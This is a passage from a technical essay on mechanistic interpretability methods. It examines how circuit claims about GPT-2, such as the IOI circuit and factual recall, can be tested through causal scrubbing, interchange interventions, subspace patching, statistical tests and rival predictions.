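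Loose definitions have a similar effect. If everything researchers call "suppression" counted as S-inhibition, the middle stage of IOI, almost every task would have that stage, because some head nearly always lowers some token's score. Most papers that describe these operations do not claim to have found S-inhibition, so the mistake would come from a reader who treated them as the same. A testable definition would require the heads to act before the movers and to change the movers' queries so that the movers attend less to the wrong candidate.

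Finally, a search can stop too early. Hanna and colleagues' threshold of 85% of the model's performance is sensible for comparing many tasks, but it ends the search at the first adequate circuit without testing whether a different one would do as well. In IOI, the naive circuit of 13 heads would have passed easily, so nobody would have needed to look for the backup name movers.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

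More than one explanation may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that meets a given set of standards. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

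Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several algorithms do this. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then outputs 1 if either is true. Both are correct on every input but use different intermediate steps.

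Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept those that made no errors. They then listed every way to interpret the neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. This gave 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations. In the algorithm-first search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as an algorithm's intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

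Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

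Weak tests may partly explain why there were so many explanations. The circuit-first search required only correct answers, so it tested something close to faithfulness. A completeness test might have eliminated many of the 85 circuits. Networks trained on several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped being significant after four gates. A language model's components have to do far more, which may constrain them further. But the algorithm-first search used interventions and still did not rule out either of two algorithms. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

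Looking for "detect, suppress, copy" in factual recall is an algorithm-first search with a single candidate. A successful search would show that the model is compatible with that algorithm, but another may fit just as well.

### Whether several valid explanations are a problem

One reply is that science often accepts more than one explanation of the same phenomenon. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Pluralists about explanation add that several accounts can coexist when they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways, but this does not remove the conflict between Méloux and colleagues' explanations, because they held both the purpose and the type of simplification fixed.

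*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the pragmatist position that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps people predict and control the model. It treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the model, built to answer a stated set of questions. On this view, two accounts of recall can both be useful. They still need testing, because they can make the same predictions on ordinary prompts but different predictions about which intervention would make the model answer "Rome".

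Finding different circuits that carry out the same computation, like those in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, would do little to weaken a claim about stages, since the stages could be the same in each. The claim is harder to defend when different algorithms fit, because "suppress the wrong country" and "select the right one" would then be competing descriptions of the same activations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same model. One is underspecification, where the data constrain the explanations too little, so it helps to restrict which ones are allowed. The other is overdetermination, where the model contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, so researchers need more targeted interventions. A model that can recall Paris through either attention heads or a late MLP alone would be overdetermined, and choosing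 the simplest circuit would hide one of the two routes.

### Causal scrubbing

Some tests do depend on the roles assigned to components. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from a proposed algorithm whose steps the researcher has matched to parts of the model. The method then replaces activations in ways that should make no difference if the algorithm and the matching are correct.

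Suppose we hypothesize that one component encodes only whether a number is greater than 3. Its activation for 5 should then be interchangeable with its activation for 8. Anything irrelevant under the hypothesis can take its activation from a random input. The method works back from the output, makes these kinds of replacements throughout the network, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

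Suppose the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name. A researcher could then replace their output with their output from a prompt with entirely different names, as long as the repeated name was in the same position, without hurting the model's performance. If the heads passed on the name itself, the replacement would hurt performance. Unlike the faithfulness score, the result of this test depends on what the researcher says the heads represent.

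One of the researchers behind the IOI circuit later tried causal scrubbing on it and reported two results informally. In one test, the MLPs could act on every route, but attention heads worked normally only if they were in the circuit, and only at the positions and through the queries, keys or values that the account specifies. The model kept 50% of its logit difference, compared with 87% in the original faithfulness test. A stricter test allowed only direct interactions between heads in the circuit, and the model kept 22%. The logit difference varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.13 around averages of 1.85 in the first test and 0.83 in the second.

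The stricter result suggests the direct links between stages explain only a modest part of the behaviour. Some of the rest probably passes through MLPs, which the original account left unexplained. Some may also be lost because the method makes many replacements at once, so small errors in the hypothesis accumulate. Even so, an IOI account that keeps a fifth to a half of the behaviour under this test is a less secure template for recall than one would expect from the 87% figure.

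According to Redwood Research, causal scrubbing tests only whether a hypothesis and a component treat the same inputs as equivalent, which is not enough to rule out every wrong hypothesis. This makes the label "suppress" hard to test on prompts with two names, because "avoid the second name" and "attend to the first name" divide those prompts in exactly the same way. The method would permit the same replacements for both, so it could not distinguish suppression from selection. Adding a third candidate would help distinguish them. A signal to avoid Italy would still let the movers attend to France or Spain, whereas a signal to attend to France would exclude Italy and Spain.

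### Interchange interventions

A related test comes from causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the proposed algorithm on one prompt but sets one step to the value it has on another prompt. The researcher then makes the corresponding change inside the model and checks whether the model's answer matches the altered algorithm's. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy.

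In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied this to a two-step algorithm for IOI, which first determines whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then uses that position to pick the answer. To find where GPT-2 small represents the position, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in the model's activations and swaps only the part along it.

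At the last token, accuracy was about 11% before layer 8 and about 70% after it. Most of the increase came from the layer's attention heads, while its MLP reached only 4%. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, who placed two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, in that layer. Leaving out either head caused the largest drops in accuracy.

The result is clearer evidence for the role than for the list of heads. No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together stayed below 20%. In the copying stage, head 9.9, the strongest name mover, also scored 0% alone, and Wu and colleagues needed up to 11 heads to approach the best result. They conclude that the heads' processing of the information is very distributed. But a head can score 0% and still have an effect, because the measure counts only interventions that change which name the model prefers. A head that moved the logit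 difference halfway towards the other name would also score 0%.

### Directions that work without being used

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a learned direction can change the model's answer in the expected way even if the model does not normally use that direction.

Their smallest example is a network that outputs its input x. It has three hidden units:

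h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ could affect it but is always 0. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the activation for an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. This sets the sum of the two units to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had changed the input to 5, because the patch used information from the disconnected unit h₁ to activate the dormant unit h₂.

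Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. The table shows how much of the IOI logit difference each patch removed. A score above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average, and a negative score means the patch increased the logit difference.

| What they patched | Direction in the layer 8 MLP | Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
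| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream, which the S-inhibition heads write to, passes these checks, but the one in the MLP fails them. DAS even found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones.

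For factual recall, they learned a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP activation. They also showed that Meng and colleagues' edits to a single MLP are roughly equivalent to this type of intervention in many middle layers. This could explain why editing can change a fact in layers where the model does not seem to store it.

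Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". In the small network, h₃ is plainly the unit that carries the signal, yet it fails the test because removing its disconnected part makes the patched output 1.8 instead of 5. They argue that ordinary representations often have such a part. They also regard an interchange accuracy of about 4% in the MLP as a failure to find anything, and point out that a percentage of the logit difference can look large when the difference is tiny. Makelov and colleagues defend the percentage measure because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

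The example of h₃ shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test on its own. It does not explain why patching the MLP's whole activation did not move the model towards the wrong name, or why random weights worked as well as trained ones. The MLP could still contain two real signals that cancel out in normal runs, but the direction would not show what role the MLP has in those runs.

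On factual recall, the two groups' criticisms support similar conclusions. Wu and colleagues object that a direction learned from and tested on the same pair of facts matches a trivial algorithm that returns the other prompt's answer. They recommend learning the direction from many examples and testing it on different ones. A direction that changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome" is therefore evidence of a mover or suppression stage only if it also works for new countries and the model uses it when running normally.

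### Statistical tests and null models

A different way to make circuit claims stricter is to state them as statistical hypotheses. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits, including the one for IOI. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. The tests allowed a range of 40% to 60%.
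- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's score on a prompt should carry no information about the intact model's score.
- Minimality: removing any of the circuit's connections should matter more than removing connections from a path added at random.

The IOI circuit failed all three tests, and removing about 20% of its connections had little effect on its faithfulness. Two circuits that researchers had built into small transformers passed all three, so passing is possible. On a more lenient test, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

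Shi and colleagues also tested whether the IOI circuit is necessary. When they replaced activations with those from counterfactual prompts, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This did not happen with zero ablation. A large loss after removing a circuit can therefore partly reflect the replacement activations, and they conclude that such a loss is not enough to judge a circuit's quality.

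None of these tests uses the stage labels, but researchers could extend them to do so. For instance, they could predict that removing the heads labelled "suppressing" will make the movers attend more to "Italy". They could then assign that label at random to other heads in the same layers and measure how often the prediction holds equally well. If it often does, the label adds little information about what the original heads do.

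*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons of this kind. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to emotion because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. The paper produces similar results with an untrained language model, in which some activations correlate with whether a film review is positive. It suggests running the same analysis on networks that are randomly initialised, partly randomised, or early in training. If a method found "detecting" and "suppressing" heads for capitals in a model that had not yet learned any capitals, the labels would describe the method or the prompt, not how the model recalls facts.

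### Rival predictions for recall

Testing the labels also requires an alternative account, such as Geva and colleagues' three steps of recall. The two accounts should lead to different predictions about how the model processes the prompt "France and Italy signed a treaty. The capital of France is".

The IOI account must be adapted first, because discarding the repeated country would lead to "Rome". In the adapted version, some heads detect which country the question is not about, others steer the movers away from it, and the movers copy the remaining country's name. A later MLP then looks up the capital, as Lv and colleagues describe. The predictions are inferences from the two accounts, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Geva and colleagues state them in this form.

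| Intervention | Detect, suppress, copy | Enrich the subject, carry the relation, extract the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first stage | The movers attend more to "Italy", and "Rome" gains on "Paris"; without a second country, little changes | "Paris" falls whether or not the prompt names a second country |
| Remove the middle stage | "Rome" gains on "Paris", but the answer is still a capital | Answers of the wrong kind, such as "French", gain on "Paris" |
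| Remove the last stage | "Paris" falls | "Paris" falls |
| Add the competing country | The suppressing heads start to change the movers' queries, which limits any gain for "Rome" | The model enriches "Italy" too, and no stage excludes it, so "Rome" gains |
| Patch the last stage's queries from a prompt that asks for the capital of Italy | The movers turn to "Italy", and "Rome" gains | Little changes, because both prompts ask for a capital |
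| Patch the last stage's queries from a prompt that asks for the language of France | Little changes, because France is still the country in question | "French" gains on "Paris" |
| Replace the values at "France" with those from before enrichment | The heads still copy "France", and the later MLP can supply "Paris" | "Paris" falls |

Studies in this field very often find that heads that write to the output are important, but removing the last stage cannot distinguish between the two accounts. The two query patches are more useful because the accounts make opposite predictions about each patch. If both patches have an effect, the queries probably carry information about the country as well as the relation, and both accounts may be partly right. If neither patch has an effect, that would count against both accounts and fit better with additive recall, in which separate components raise the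 score of "Paris" without influencing one another.

The value patch needs more care. Merullo and colleagues found that the movers for capitals depend mainly on their values, which fits the right-hand column, but they used prompts that name only one country.

### Analogy as a source of hypotheses

Starting from IOI can still be reasonable, because researchers cannot test every possible algorithm. Even for XOR, Méloux and colleagues counted 56 distinct formulas that used only basic logic gates to a depth of three, and they note that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test. Discussing causal abstraction, Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses can miss the structure that is there. A known circuit at least provides a hypothesis with defined parts and tools for measuring them.

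The analogy with IOI has already helped Merullo and colleagues find four shared movers in the recall of capitals and repair the model's performance on the Colored Objects task. Studying a head outside IOI can also correct its label. McDougall and colleagues, for example, found that "negative name mover" was too narrow a name for head 10.7.

Yan and Jia's study of lists made the analogy with IOI testable by setting out a rival to the IOI-like mechanism. Their evidence counted to some extent against the analogy.

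For recall, the analogy would become a finding if researchers defined each stage before looking at the heads, and the predictions that distinguish the analogy from the rival account then held for countries and wordings they had not used to find the circuit. They would have to intervene on the links between stages, because evidence that a head matters fits both accounts, and the effects would have to be larger than those of randomly labelled heads. If a prediction fails and the researchers redefine "suppress" to fit the result, they have a new hypothesis and need to test it on new prompts.
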